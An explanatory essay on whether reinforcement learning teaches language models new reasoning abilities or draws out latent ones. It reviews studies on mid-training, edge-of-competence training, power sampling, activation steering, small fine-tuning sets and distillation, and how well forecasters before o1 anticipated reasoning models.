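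The team mid-trained the final Llama models on 220 billion tokens. After reinforcement learning, these models performed about as well as Qwen2.5 models of the same size, so Llama's earlier weakness came from its training rather than its design. But mid-training on this much text counts as teaching, and the Llama models that caught up with Qwen were no longer the original base models. A larger Llama model had also cleaned up and rewritten the main mid-training dataset, so some of the benefit may have come from that model.

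*OctoThinker* also found that longer mid-training improved the results of later reinforcement learning, often with little gain in the base model's own scores. Two base models can therefore score alike on standard tests but respond very differently to the same reinforcement learning.

### Models with a known education

Nobody outside Meta or Alibaba knows exactly what data the base models in all these studies were trained on. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) avoided this problem in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* by training their own models from scratch, with only 100 million parameters, on 10 billion tokens of computer-generated word problems. They therefore knew every kind of problem in the training data.

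One of their examples asks how many public high schools there are in the fictional city of Evervale. The solution goes through these steps:

1. Westhaven has 3 public high schools, the same number of elementary schools, and 2 medical schools, which makes 8 schools.
2. Brightford has as many medical schools as Westhaven has schools, so it has 8.
3. Evervale has twice as many medical schools as Brightford, so it has 16.
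4. If Evervale has x public high schools, it has x + 2 elementary schools, because the problem sets that number at Westhaven's 2 medical schools more.
5. Evervale has 22 schools in all, so x + (x + 2) + 16 = 22, and x = 2.

Each step is trivial, and a problem's difficulty comes from the number of steps, which the researchers measured by counting arithmetic operations. They could also present the same underlying problem as a story about zoo animals or a film festival. A solution counted as correct only if the answer and every intermediate value were right, which rules out lucky guesses.

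The base model was trained on problems with 2 to 10 operations. With 128 attempts at each problem, it solved nearly all of those with 2 to 10 operations, some with 11 to 14, and almost none with 15 to 20. The team then applied GRPO using problems from different parts of this range.

On problems of the length the model had already learned to solve, reinforcement learning raised pass@1 but not pass@128, whichever problems the team used for training. Yue and colleagues found the same pattern on competition mathematics. However, training on problems with 11 to 14 operations raised pass@128 by up to 42 points, both on problems of that length and on problems with 15 to 20 operations. The base model could hardly ever solve the longer problems, and this training did not include them. Training on problems with 17 to 20 operations achieved little because the model almost never earned a reward.

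New combinations therefore appeared when the training problems were just beyond what the model could do reliably, a level of difficulty that Zhang and colleagues call the edge of competence. They argue that it reconciles conflicting findings on whether reinforcement learning produces new abilities. Studies that find no new ability tend to use mathematics and programming, which pretraining covers heavily, while studies that find one tend to use artificial tasks that pretraining barely covers. As an example of the latter, Zhang and colleagues cite Yuan and colleagues (2025), whose models learned through reinforcement learning to combine functions in ways that their base models could not.

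They also tested how much a model needs to have seen of a subject before reinforcement learning can transfer a skill to it. They taught models to solve long problems in one kind of story and varied how often a second kind appeared in pretraining, always in its simplest two-operation form. When the second kind made up 0.1% of pretraining or less, reinforcement learning did not transfer the skill. At 1%, it did, even on problems with 20 operations, with gains of up to 60 points. But 0.1% was enough when the second kind included long problems as well as simple ones.

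These results show that reinforcement learning can extend a skill well past the range in which the model learned it, but only by building on component skills the model already had. How far they apply to real models is uncertain. The networks are thousands of times smaller than V3-Base, and a 20-operation problem uses the same few operations as a 10-operation one, whereas competition mathematics sometimes requires an idea as well as a longer chain of steps. The results could also be interpreted as elicitation, on the grounds that the model had already learned how to chain steps and only needed practice in doing so for longer.

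### How eliciting shades into creating

Suppose a problem requires ten steps in a row, and a base model gets each one right with probability 0.1. If the steps are independent, the chance of a complete solution is 0.1¹⁰, or one in 10 billion. In practice, the base model can't solve this problem. Even if DeepSeek had used all 5.3 million of R1-Zero's attempts on it, the chance of at least one success would have been about 1 in 1,900.

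Now suppose the training set also contains problems that need only the first step, others that need the first two, and so on. The model solves the one-step problems 10% of the time, so about 81% of groups of 16 attempts contain a success to learn from. If practice raises its reliability on that step to 90%, it will then solve two-step problems 0.9 × 0.1 = 9% of the time, which is still often enough for the algorithm to learn from. By the last stage, the model has nine practised steps and one new one, so it succeeds 0.9⁹ × 0.1 = 3.9% of the time, and nearly half of the groups still contain a success. When it has practised all ten steps, it solves the full problem 0.9¹⁰ = 35% of the time.

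Each stage of training only made the model more reliable at something it already did one time in ten, and almost everyone would call that elicitation. Together, the stages raised the success rate on a problem from one in 10 billion attempts to one in three, which most people would call a new ability. No particular stage marks the point where elicitation became a new ability.

The answer also depends on the available tools, which can make the same unchanged base model either hopeless or quite capable. If somebody could check each step as the model wrote it and let it retry until the step was right, it would need about ten tries per step, or 100 in total.

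In real training, the steps of a proof aren't independent, and practising one often improves others, which would make learning faster than in this example. But real problem sets don't always include the easier versions, and a model that faces only the ten-step problem will fail every time and learn nothing. Whether reinforcement learning can go beyond the base model therefore depends partly on whether the training problems cover the range of difficulty without large gaps.

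### Longer training and harder problems

If this argument is right, training longer on progressively harder problems should extend what a model can do. Two projects claim to have shown this on pretrained models.

Nvidia's *ProRL* (2025) claims in its full title that prolonged reinforcement learning "expands reasoning boundaries". Zhang and colleagues cite its success on artificial reasoning tasks where the base model does badly, which fits their theory. The strongest objection comes from the sampling study by Wu, Xuan and colleagues, in which the second version of the ProRL model lost more than three problems for each one it gained, even with thousands of attempts. This contradicts the claim that long training expands coverage overall, but is compatible with the weaker claim that it makes some new problems solvable. *ProRL* also started from a model distilled from R1 rather than a plain base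 model.

*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) uses a curriculum to try to move models gradually from problems they can solve to harder ones. The team put five models, some of them already post-trained, through three rounds of training on competition mathematics. In each round, they first sampled 256 answers to every training problem and sorted the problems by how many attempts the model needed. They then picked 10 problems that the model could only just solve and 10 that it just failed to solve, and fine-tuned it on a stronger model's worked solutions. Finally, they trained it with GRPO on problems suited to its current level.

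On AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and MATH-500, average pass@256 rose 9.8 points above the starting models, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by half a point. Counting each model separately, the starting models had failed 538 problems in all 256 attempts. After the three rounds, they solved 226 of these, but 350 problems were still unsolved, so they must also have failed 38 that they had solved before.

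The main weakness in this evidence is that the training included a stronger model's solutions. There were only twenty examples a round, but Gandhi and colleagues showed that brief training on examples can change how a model responds to reinforcement learning. The method differs from ordinary training in both the order of the problems and the use of these solutions, so the comparison can't show that the order made the difference. The result supports the view that a small amount of outside help can get a model past a point where reinforcement learning alone gives it nothing to learn from.

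Some of the starting scores are also suspiciously low. The team measured Qwen2.5-7B at 17.7% on MATH-500 with one attempt, while Yue and colleagues measured it at 34.5%. A model distilled from an updated version of R1 scored 0% on AIME 2024 with one attempt and 16.7% with 256. The tests may have failed to recognise correct answers or cut off long ones, in which case part of the improvement came from learning to finish within the limits. The starting model may have been able to solve some of the 226 problems with a few hundred more attempts.

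### What small runs can show about large ones

Nearly all of these experiments are far smaller than R1-Zero's training, which started the debate. Shao and colleagues' runs lasted 300 steps, compared with 10,400 for R1-Zero. Liu and colleagues trained their best model, which scores 43.3% on AIME 2024, in 27 hours on eight processors. Those 216 processor-hours are about one five-hundredth of what R1-Zero took, although DeepSeek used a different type of processor.

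Other developers have used more processor-hours for reinforcement learning than R1-Zero took, as MiniMax did with M1. The last stage of reinforcement learning for Olmo 3.1 Think took about 113,000 processor-hours, slightly more than R1-Zero's whole run, though the model has a twentieth as many parameters. These examples cover only developers that publish their figures, and OpenAI did not publish them for o1.

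Shao and colleagues say that reinforcement learning brings out latent abilities instead of teaching new ones, "at least at the compute scales of open-source post-training pipelines". A run of a few hundred steps will mostly reinforce what the model already does often enough to be rewarded, such as writing Python or using the answer box, and it ends before many small improvements could add up. If such a run produces no new abilities, that is good evidence about training with little compute but weak evidence about a run hundreds of times longer.

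More computing power doesn't guarantee new abilities either, as the falling coverage in Yue and colleagues' own run showed. Using a hundred times more of it on a fixed set of problems may only make the model more consistent. If the developer also keeps adding problems at the edge of the model's ability, the model is much more likely to reach solutions that the base model would almost never produce.

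## Getting the same reasoning without reinforcement learning

If a base model already has most of the ability that reinforcement learning seems to give it, a method that teaches it almost nothing should produce most of the same improvement. If such a method worked, it would show that the ability can be drawn out reliably with little effort.

The argument depends on how much the method brings in from outside. Changing the way a program samples tokens brings in nothing, whereas worked solutions from a stronger model bring in a great deal. Researchers usually report the result as

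share recovered = (score with the method − base score) / (trained model's score − base score)

If reinforcement learning raises a score from 50% to 75% and another method raises it to 70%, that method recovers 80% of the gain. A bad prompt that lowers the base score inflates this share.

### Voting

A majority vote needs no answer key or second model, but it improved GPT-4o's score little on AIME 2024, from 9.3% to 13.4% with 64 attempts. More attempts would hardly have helped, because a vote that large almost always selects the model's most common answer. Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *s1*, got a similar result with Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, Alibaba's post-trained version of Qwen2.5-32B. With voting among up to 64 answers, it never matched a version they fine-tuned on worked solutions.

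### Sampling from a sharpened distribution

Voting uses only the final answers and ignores how probable the reasoning is under the model. *Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) uses that probability. A language model gives every complete response a probability, the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Karan and Du raise this probability to the fourth power and try to sample responses in proportion to the result. If one response is twice as likely as another under the base model, it becomes 16 times as likely. This helps if the model tends to give sound reasoning a higher probability than unsound reasoning.

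Lowering the temperature, a common setting, also sharpens a model's output, but one token at a time. Suppose a solution can begin in two ways. The first opening has a probability of 40% and only one continuation. The second has a probability of 60% but splits evenly among three continuations, so each complete response has a probability of 20%. Suppose also that sharpening raises each probability to the fourth power and rescales the results to sum to 1. Sharpening token by token then picks the second opening 84% of the time, because 0.6⁴ is about five times 0.4⁴. Sharpening whole responses picks the first opening 84% of the time, because 0.4⁴ is more than five times 3 × 0.2⁴. Karan and Du argue that sharpening whole responses suits reasoning, where a likely early step may lead only to weak continuations.

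No computer can list every possible response, so they approximate the sharpened distribution with a standard statistical procedure called Metropolis–Hastings:

1. The base model writes a block of 192 tokens at low temperature.
2. The program picks a random point in the text so far, and the model rewrites everything after it.
3. The program accepts the new version with probability min(1, (p(new)/p(old))⁴ × q(old)/q(new)). Here p is a version's probability under the base model, and q is the chance that the rewriting step would produce it.
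4. After ten such attempts, the model adds another block to the surviving version, and the process repeats until the response is complete.

This method, called power sampling, uses no training, answer key or second model. Karan and Du compared it with GRPO on several models, including Qwen2.5-Math-7B. HumanEval is the set of 164 programming problems that Chen, Tworek and colleagues wrote to test Codex.

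| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | MATH-500 | HumanEval | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 49.6% | 32.9% | 27.8% |
| Low temperature | 69.0% | 51.2% | 35.3% |
| Power sampling | 74.8% | 57.3% | 38.9% |
| After GRPO | 78.5% | 53.7% | 39.9% |

On MATH-500, power sampling recovers 87% of the gain from reinforcement learning. Lowering the temperature alone recovers 67%, so most of the gain comes from making the model less random. Power sampling beats GRPO at programming, but the GRPO model was trained only on mathematics problems, so this result is weak evidence about reinforcement learning in general.

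The method generates about 8.8 times as many tokens as ordinary sampling for responses that average 679 tokens. This multiplier grows in proportion to response length, because the model keeps rewriting a longer text. With the same settings, a response of 6,500 tokens would require about 85 times as many tokens as ordinary sampling. *Power-SMC* (2026) reports that developing many candidate responses in parallel gives comparable accuracy at 7 to 40 times the speed.

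Karan and Du didn't test the method on AIME, where reasoning models have made much larger gains. MATH-500 is also a poor test for Qwen models, which can complete many of its problems from memory. Models assign high probability to solutions they have memorised, so sharpening may partly have made the model recite them more reliably.

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, ran the harder test, using base models that they had also trained with reinforcement learning. On MATH-500, power sampling beat sampling at a moderate temperature by 2.4 to 3.5 points, or between 18% and 27% of the gain from training. On AIME it brought no consistent improvement:

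| Qwen3-4B-Base | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 10.0% | 9.6% |
| Most probable token each time | 16.7% | 13.3% |
| Power sampling | 9.6% | 13.8% |
| After reinforcement learning | 23.1% | 22.9% |

Power sampling also roughly doubled the share of AIME responses that ended in repetition, from 6.7% to 13.1%. Repetitive text is easy to predict, so a method that favors probable text can get stuck in it. The team limited responses to 8,192 tokens. A longer limit or more rewriting might have helped, but would have required much more computation.

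*A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test-Time Sharpening LLMs* (Talwar, Nemeth and Moss, 2026) questions whether these methods work for the reason their inventors give. It shows that the samplers don't reach the sharpened distribution with a realistic amount of computing, and in practice mostly keep whichever version is more probable. Much simpler selection methods do nearly as well. On MATH-500, Qwen2.5-7B scored 63.1% at low temperature and 70.6% with Power-SMC. Sampling several low-temperature responses and keeping the one with the highest average token probability raised the low-temperature score to 67.2%. The model scored 70.0% when 16 responses were developed in parallel and replaced every 64 tokens with copies of the four most probable.

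When Talwar and colleagues fine-tuned the same base model to match the sharpened distribution more closely, its responses became too short to be useful, because every extra token lowers a response's total probability. This result counts against the theory behind power sampling, but not against the argument that the base model already had the ability, since the simpler methods also rely only on the base model's probabilities. That argument is reasonably strong for problems with short solutions and weak for AIME.

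### Steering a base model from inside

*Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* tests the base model more directly, by changing its internal activity while it writes. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) first recorded a reasoning model's activity during each sentence it wrote. They sorted the sentences into 5 to 15 kinds of reasoning step, which might include checking a result or setting a subgoal. For each kind, they then looked for a pattern that, when added to the base model's activity, would push it towards the reasoning model's choices.

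To solve a new problem, both models read the text as it grows. If they would choose the same next token, the program uses it. If they disagree, the program uses the reasoning model's activity to determine which kind of step comes next and adds the matching pattern. The base model then writes the token.

The team tried this on four Open-Reasoner-Zero models, which zero-RL had produced from Qwen2.5 base models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. Steering only about 5% to 12% of the tokens recovered, on average, about 76% of the gain on three sets of mathematics problems. That average includes the easy school-level problems of GSM8K. On competition problems, steering recovered only 49% to 60% of the gain for the two larger models. It raised the 32-billion-parameter base model's score on MATH-500 from 61.1% to 81.8%, while the trained model scored 95.8%.

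The method relies heavily on the trained model. The team used that model's outputs as the target when working out the patterns and how strongly to apply them, and the method also uses the model to choose where to steer and which kind of step to encourage. In tests on two of the model pairs, choosing the kind of step at random cut the share recovered from about 77% to between 20% and 28%. Steering at random positions cut it to 28% for the larger model and left the smaller one worse than its base.

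Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use reasoning skills it already has. Their results support this, but knowing when to check a step or give up on an approach is a large part of being good at mathematics. They therefore concede more than it seems to the view that reinforcement learning teaches new abilities.

Zhang, Lu and colleagues used a simpler method with Qwen3-4B-Base. They let the base model write, but wherever its most probable next token differed from the trained version's, they inserted the trained version's token. About 4% of the tokens came from the trained model. On 120 AIME problems from 2022 to 2025, the base model's score rose from 10.0% to 18.4%, and this increase was 90.5% of the gain from reinforcement learning. Inserting the base model's own most probable token at such points, after the same opening word, gave only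 14.7%, so the improvement did not come just from making the output less random.

The responses averaged 6,217 tokens, so four percent amounts to about 250 decisions by the trained model in each response. Each decision also affected everything the base model wrote afterwards. The result shows that the two models differ at relatively few points, but not that the base model could have found the right choices alone.

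One of those choices, the opening word, is much stronger evidence of latent ability. The trained model nearly always began with "Alright", and forcing the base model to begin with that word raised its score to 13.2%, which accounts for 35% of the gain. A single token carries fewer than 20 bits of information, far too little to teach a model mathematics, so the word must have triggered a way of working that the base model already had. The other 65% remains unexplained, and the team's fixed rules for inserting words such as "Wait" didn't reproduce the benefit of the later choices.

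### A thousand worked solutions

In early 2025, two groups fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on about a thousand examples and got large improvements on AIME 2024. Alibaba had already post-trained this model, so the results show what a small amount of extra training can add to a post-trained model rather than to a base model.

For *s1*, Muennighoff and colleagues collected 59,029 questions and had Google's Gemini Flash Thinking, a reasoning model, write out its reasoning for each. They removed questions that either of two Qwen models could answer and selected 1,000 from 50 subject areas, favouring those with long reasoning. Fine-tuning on these took 26 minutes on 16 processors and raised the score from 26.7% to 50.0%. Preventing the model from ending its reasoning and inserting "Wait" instead raised the score further, to 56.7%.

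Only 53.6% of the solutions in the training set were correct, which suggests the model was learning how to work through a problem more than it was learning mathematics. Gandhi and colleagues had similar success on Countdown when they trained on solutions that ended in a wrong answer. Muennighoff and colleagues think the model had already learned to reason from its pretraining text and the examples just activated the ability. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) goes further and takes the result to show that reasoning is latent in pretrained models.

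*LIMO* (Ye, Huang and colleagues, 2025) used 817 examples to raise the score from 16.5% to 57.1%. Its starting score differs from the one in *s1* because *LIMO* averaged 16 attempts per problem, whereas *s1* used one attempt with no randomness. Qwen1.5-32B-Chat, an older model with the same size and design as the Qwen2.5 model but trained on less mathematics and code, scored only 10.0% after training on the same 817 examples. Most of the ability must therefore have come from what Qwen2.5 had learned earlier, rather than from the examples.

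But the examples contained a lot of information. A thousand solutions of 4,000 tokens each would come to 4 million tokens, and the model learns from predicting each one. R1-Zero's rewards contained less than a megabyte of information in total. By that measure, fine-tuning on a small set of solutions can give a model more outside information than a long run of reinforcement learning, although the model would already be able to predict much of the text.

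The solutions also came largely from models that could already reason at length. Gemini Flash Thinking wrote all of those in *s1*. Ye and colleagues used solutions written by people, by DeepSeek's R1 and by a model distilled from R1. In both projects, the fine-tuning may therefore have relied heavily on earlier reinforcement learning in another model.

Selecting the examples carefully added more information. Ye and colleagues started with tens of millions of problems, kept ones that even R1 often failed, and read through the solutions to decide what made a good one. In a separate test on 500 problems, training on the best-rated solutions gave an AIME score about 15 points higher than training on the worst-rated. Muennighoff and colleagues got 50.0% with their selected set, but only 36.7% with 1,000 examples chosen at random from their collection. The test has 30 problems, so this is a difference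 of four problems, and the exact size of the effect is uncertain.

### Distillation from a reasoning model

In DeepSeek's experiments, distillation was a better way to make a good small model than reinforcement learning. The company fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on about 800,000 examples from the process that produced R1, and the resulting model scored 72.6% on AIME 2024. Reinforcement learning applied directly to the same base model reached 47.0%.

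Distillation gives weaker evidence than reinforcement learning about what the student model already knew, because it teaches the student to reproduce solutions that it might never have found itself in a million attempts. A high score afterwards could mean that the teacher drew out an existing ability or that it supplied a new one.

Yue and colleagues favour the second explanation and conclude that distillation adds new reasoning patterns. In their sampling tests, models trained by reinforcement learning stayed within the range of problems their base models could already solve, but a model distilled from R1 solved more problems than its base even when both had many attempts. Venhoff and colleagues' results are consistent with this. Steering recovered only about 11% of the gain for four models distilled from R1, compared with 76% for the models trained by reinforcement learning. They acknowledge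 that their method may be worse at capturing what distillation changes. Steering also recovered more of the gain in the larger distilled models than in the smaller ones, perhaps because larger base models can already do more of what the teacher demonstrates.

Scores that Muennighoff and colleagues collected suggest another reason for caution. All the students below came from versions of Qwen2.5-32B.

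| Teacher | Teacher's AIME 2024 score | Training examples | Student's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 50.0% | 17,000 | 43.3% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 60.0% | 1,000 | 50.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 60.0% | 59,000 | 53.3% |
| R1 | 79.8% | 17,000 | 63.3% |
| R1 | 79.8% | 800,000 | 72.6% |

Every student scored somewhat below its teacher, and better teachers produced better students. Training on 59 times as many of Gemini's solutions added only one more correct answer out of 30. If the examples merely activated a fixed ability in Qwen2.5-32B, the choice of teacher should have mattered less than it did. The projects also chose their questions differently, so the teacher may not explain the whole pattern, but the scores seem to depend on the teacher as well as the student.

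### What anyone could have tried before o1

Before OpenAI announced o1 in September 2024, testers could already use majority voting, low temperatures and selection by probability. Chen, Tworek and colleagues had picked Codex's answers by average token probability in 2021. Power sampling had not been published, but its main procedure dates from 1953, and Karan and Du cite a 2024 study that used a version of that procedure with language models. Anyone with an open base model and enough computing power could have run power sampling. It would probably have raised the MATH-500 score a lot and changed the AIME score little.

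Testers could also have tried thousands of opening words on problems with known answers, but they might not have found one as useful as "Alright". That word works on Qwen3, a 2025 model, apparently because its training data contained similar openings. Earlier base models may have had no equivalent.

The methods that recovered the most reasoning ability could not have been used before reasoning models existed. Researchers were already steering language models in 2023, but Venhoff and colleagues' method needs a trained reasoning model to determine where to steer. Token replacement, as done by Zhang, Lu and colleagues, also needs one, as does distillation from R1.

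Fine-tuning on a thousand examples is a borderline case. Ye and colleagues compare their work with LIMA, a 2023 project that used a similarly small set to teach a model how to respond to users. They argue that the same approach could not work for reasoning until base models had more mathematical training and models could think at length. In principle, someone could have paid mathematicians to write a thousand long solutions, including their doubts and false starts. Neither *s1* nor *LIMO* tested a set written entirely by people, so they don't show whether this would have worked.

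Ye and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 100,000 solutions from NuminaMath, a large public collection of step-by-step answers from 2024, and its AIME score fell from 16.5% to 6.5%. A tester who had run this obvious experiment on a similar model before o1 could easily have concluded, wrongly, that the model had no further reasoning ability to draw out.

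## What was predicted before September 2024, and what can be predicted now

Research published before o1 gave a better idea of this unused ability than fine-tuning did. From 2021 on, researchers repeatedly found that existing models could solve far more problems than they usually did, and a few people predicted that someone would find a way to use that ability.

It is easy to give old papers too much credit in hindsight. A prediction could be right about the direction (existing models would reason much better without a new base model), the method (reinforcement learning on a model's own chains of thought), the size of the gain, or its date. Most predictions made before September 2024 were right about the direction, and some were right about the method.

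### Signs in the technical papers

Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI (2021) provided the clearest early sign in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*. They introduced GSM8K, fine-tuned GPT-3 models on it, and trained a verifier, a second model that judges whether a solution is correct. They labeled the verifier's training examples using only the final answers. Letting the verifier choose among 100 solutions helped about as much as making the model 30 times larger, so the good solutions must already have been among the samples.

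The same paper shows how badly a trend can mislead. Cobbe and colleagues extrapolated from their fine-tuned models and estimated that a model would need 10¹⁶ parameters to solve 80% of GSM8K, though they called this extrapolation naive. Eight months later, Google's Minerva solved 78.5% with 540 billion parameters, nearly 20,000 times fewer. The estimate had assumed that the method would stay the same, but Minerva had extra training on technical text, wrote out its reasoning and took a majority vote among 40 attempts.

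Cobbe and colleagues also noticed that repeated training on the same problems kept raising the score with one attempt per problem but lowered the score with 100. Yue and colleagues reported much the same trade-off for reinforcement learning in 2025.

Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, came closest to the method that later worked. Their procedure starts with a pretrained model and a few worked examples:

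1. The model writes out reasoning and an answer for each training question.
2. If the answer is wrong, the model sees the right one and tries to write reasoning that leads to it.
3. The program keeps only the reasoning that ends in a correct answer, and fine-tunes the original model on it.
4. The improved model starts again from the first step.

Zelikman and colleagues point out that this loop approximates reinforcement learning. In the general formula for post-training, the weight w is 1 for an attempt that reaches the right answer and 0 for one that doesn't. GRPO adds negative weights for the failures. After this training, a 6-billion-parameter model scored 72.5% on a test of common sense, against 73.0% for a fine-tuned model 30 times its size. It also learned to add numbers of up to five digits with 89.5% accuracy. With worked examples alone, it had scored less than 1% on two-digit sums.

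The core of the recipe was therefore public two and a half years before o1. But the tasks were easy, so success on them was weak evidence of how the recipe would do on competition mathematics. DeepSeek's later failures with its 7- and 16-billion-parameter models suggest that many base models of 2022 would have gained little on harder problems.

The next sign came from *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (2022), which reported that majority voting raised the largest Minerva model's score on MATH from 33.6% to 50.3%. The gain from voting soon levelled off, with 64 attempts giving 97% of the accuracy that a much larger number would. But pass@k kept rising, so the model was still producing correct answers that voting did not select.

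By May 2023 OpenAI had a much stronger base model, GPT-4. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, gave it some extra mathematical training and generated 1,860 solutions to each of 500 MATH problems, the set now known as MATH-500. A reward model trained on human judgements of individual steps chose one solution per problem, and 78.2% of its choices had the right answer. Because it chose only from the generated solutions, coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct answer among those solutions, was at least 78.2%. A careful reader could have inferred that training might eventually bring the single-attempt score close to that figure.

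Lightman and colleagues called reinforcement learning on the model that writes the solutions "a natural next step" and deliberately left it out. They predicted the reward less well. They mainly found that judging each step works much better than judging the final answer, and they collected 800,000 human labels to do it, but R1-Zero later managed without any such labels. Their result also didn't extend smoothly to harder problems, since the same method got 53.2% on recent questions from the AMC contests, which students take to qualify for AIME.

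Two papers from the summer of 2024 measured the unused ability more directly. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) gave a DeepSeek programming model 250 attempts at each of a set of real software problems. It solved 56% at least once, compared with 15.9% on a single attempt and 43% for the best single-attempt system of the time. This gain was usable because the tests that come with such problems can identify a working attempt. In mathematics, the gain was mostly not usable. The paper's December 2024 version, which appeared after o1, reports that the share of MATH problems that Llama-3-8B-Instruct solved at least once rose from 82.9% with 100 samples to 98.4% with 10,000, while the accuracy of the best method for choosing an answer rose by less than a percentage point.

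Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, studied how best to use computing power while a model answers. They found that extra computing at this stage could make a small model better than one 14 times larger, which is close to the idea behind o1. The comparison covers only problems that the small model already sometimes solved.

### Explicit predictions

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, tried to measure all such improvements on one scale. They define the compute-equivalent gain as C′/C, where C is the computing power used to train the original model and C′ is the computing power needed to train an unimproved model that performs as well as the improved one. A gain of 5 means that the improvement raises performance as much as using five times the computing power in training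 would.

Most of the techniques Davidson and colleagues surveyed had a gain above 5, and some exceeded 20. The fine-tuning typically used less than 1% as much compute as the original training. They predicted that such low-compute improvements would continue and that developers would combine them. Both predictions were correct, although R1-Zero's reinforcement learning used 3.8% as much compute as the original training, more than most of their examples.

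Their figures were less helpful for predicting the size of the next improvement, because the gain depends heavily on the test. They estimated the gain from OpenAI's instruction training at more than 3,900 for following instructions and at nothing for many other language tasks. The gain from Minerva's extra training combined with voting was more than 6 on two science benchmarks and more than 2,000 on two mathematics benchmarks. A forecaster who relied only on the "5 to 20" range would have expected a modest improvement, but the mathematics results showed that a much larger one was possible.

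They also relied on other people's published results and often could give only a lower bound on the gain, by finding a larger unimproved model that the improved one had beaten. This method doesn't work for an advance like o1. If no model without the new training comes close to o1's score on AIME, estimating the gain means guessing how large a model would have to be to match it.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the most accurate public prediction in his June 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He used the word "unhobbling" for changes that let a model use ability it already has, and gave chain of thought as an example. He suggested that a little reinforcement learning might teach a model to correct its errors, make plans and search through possible solutions, because it already had most of the raw ability. He guessed that if models could make good use of 10,000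 times as much computation for thinking, the benefit might be roughly as large as the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4.

This described o1 well three months before its release. But Aschenbrenner had left OpenAI only that spring and may have known about the project, so his success doesn't show that an outsider could have predicted it. His estimate of the size also drew partly on experiments with board games, and he gave no date for this step.

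None of these works predicted when the advance would come, so the table has grades only for the other three points. The grades for size are generous, because nobody gave a figure for the hard problems on which o1 improved most.

| Work | Figure a reader could have extrapolated | Direction | Method | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cobbe and colleagues, 2021 | a verifier is worth 30 times the model size | right | partly | partly |
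| Zelikman and colleagues, 2022 | training on its own correct reasoning is worth 30 times the model size | right | right | partly |
| *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models*, 2022 | voting adds 16.7 points on MATH | right | no | no |
| Lightman and colleagues, 2023 | GPT-4's coverage of MATH-500 is at least 78.2% | right | partly | partly |
| Davidson and colleagues, 2023 | most improvements are worth over 5 times the training | right | partly | partly |
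| Aschenbrenner, 2024 | thinking longer might be worth a GPT generation | right | right | partly |
| Brown and colleagues, 2024 | 250 attempts raise 15.9% to 56% | right | no | partly |
| Snell and colleagues, 2024 | computing at answer time can beat a model 14 times larger | right | partly | partly |

Some forecasts for MATH did give dates, and the best known proved too low two years before o1. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts of the best score on several benchmarks. The combined forecast for MATH was 12.7% by June 2022 and about 50% by June 2025. Minerva scored 50.3% at the end of June 2022, three years earlier than forecast. It was trained without reinforcement learning, so forecasters were underestimating AI progress in mathematics well before reasoning models appeared.

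### What people at OpenAI expected

Some of OpenAI's expectations leaked in July 2024, when Reuters reported that the company was developing a reasoning technology code-named Strawberry, which involved a specialised kind of post-training. One source compared it to STaR. Another said that OpenAI had tested a model that scored above 90% on MATH, though Reuters could not establish whether it belonged to the same project. Anyone who believed the report could have predicted the direction of the work, roughly the method, and perhaps the size of the improvement two months before the release.

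OpenAI's researchers described their expectations only after o1 was out and known to work. In Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *Noam Brown, Ilge Akkaya & Hunter Lightman of OpenAI's o1 Research Team*, Brown says the team was convinced that "something in this direction was promising" but that the path was never clear. Much of the earlier research had failed. Akkaya says that for a long time it wasn't obvious to her.

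Lightman's account is the most informative, because he was the lead author of *Let's Verify Step by Step* and had spent most of his time at OpenAI on mathematics. He admits he was at first less convinced than Noam Brown. He had been waiting to see a model backtrack, but had come to think it would never happen because language models only predict one token after another. Then a model from one training run beat all the team's specialised mathematical systems, and its chains of thought included remarks such as "Wait, this is wrong." Cobbe and colleagues had raised the same doubt in 2021, writing that models of this kind "have no mechanism to correct their own errors."

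The person who had probably studied GPT-4's mathematical solutions most closely did not expect the backtracking that made o1 famous. Later work suggests he could partly have anticipated it, since V3-Base sometimes backtracks before any reinforcement learning, but the older GPT-4 base model may have done so much less.

Noam Brown recalls that the team discussed at length how to produce backtracking and self-correction. They then tried simply letting the model think for longer, "at least as a baseline," and the behaviours appeared without anyone designing them.

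A third account includes older evidence. At an OpenAI event in October 2024, Giambattista Parascandolo, a researcher at the company, showed slides that he said he had made in 2021, soon after joining. In one, GPT-3 was asked for the total weight of 29 bags of potatoes plus 17 more, at 7 kilograms a bag. It answered 46 kilograms, but when asked to think first, it correctly answered 322. In another, GPT-3 gave the correct count of a list of objects a probability of only 2% until the prompt told it to work step by step.

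Parascandolo said that prompting soon reached its limits because people rarely write down their inner monologue, so models had few examples to learn from. Many people hoped that reinforcement learning would let a model develop its own way of reasoning. If his dates are right, some people at OpenAI had the direction and the method in mind about three years before the release, though this doesn't show that they predicted the method would work.

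### How large the surprise was

The Epoch Capabilities Index, made by the research group Epoch AI, combines many AI benchmarks into a single scale. The best score was 130.0 in June 2024. o1-preview reached 135.9 in September, and o1 reached 142.7 in December, 12.7 points above the best score in June.

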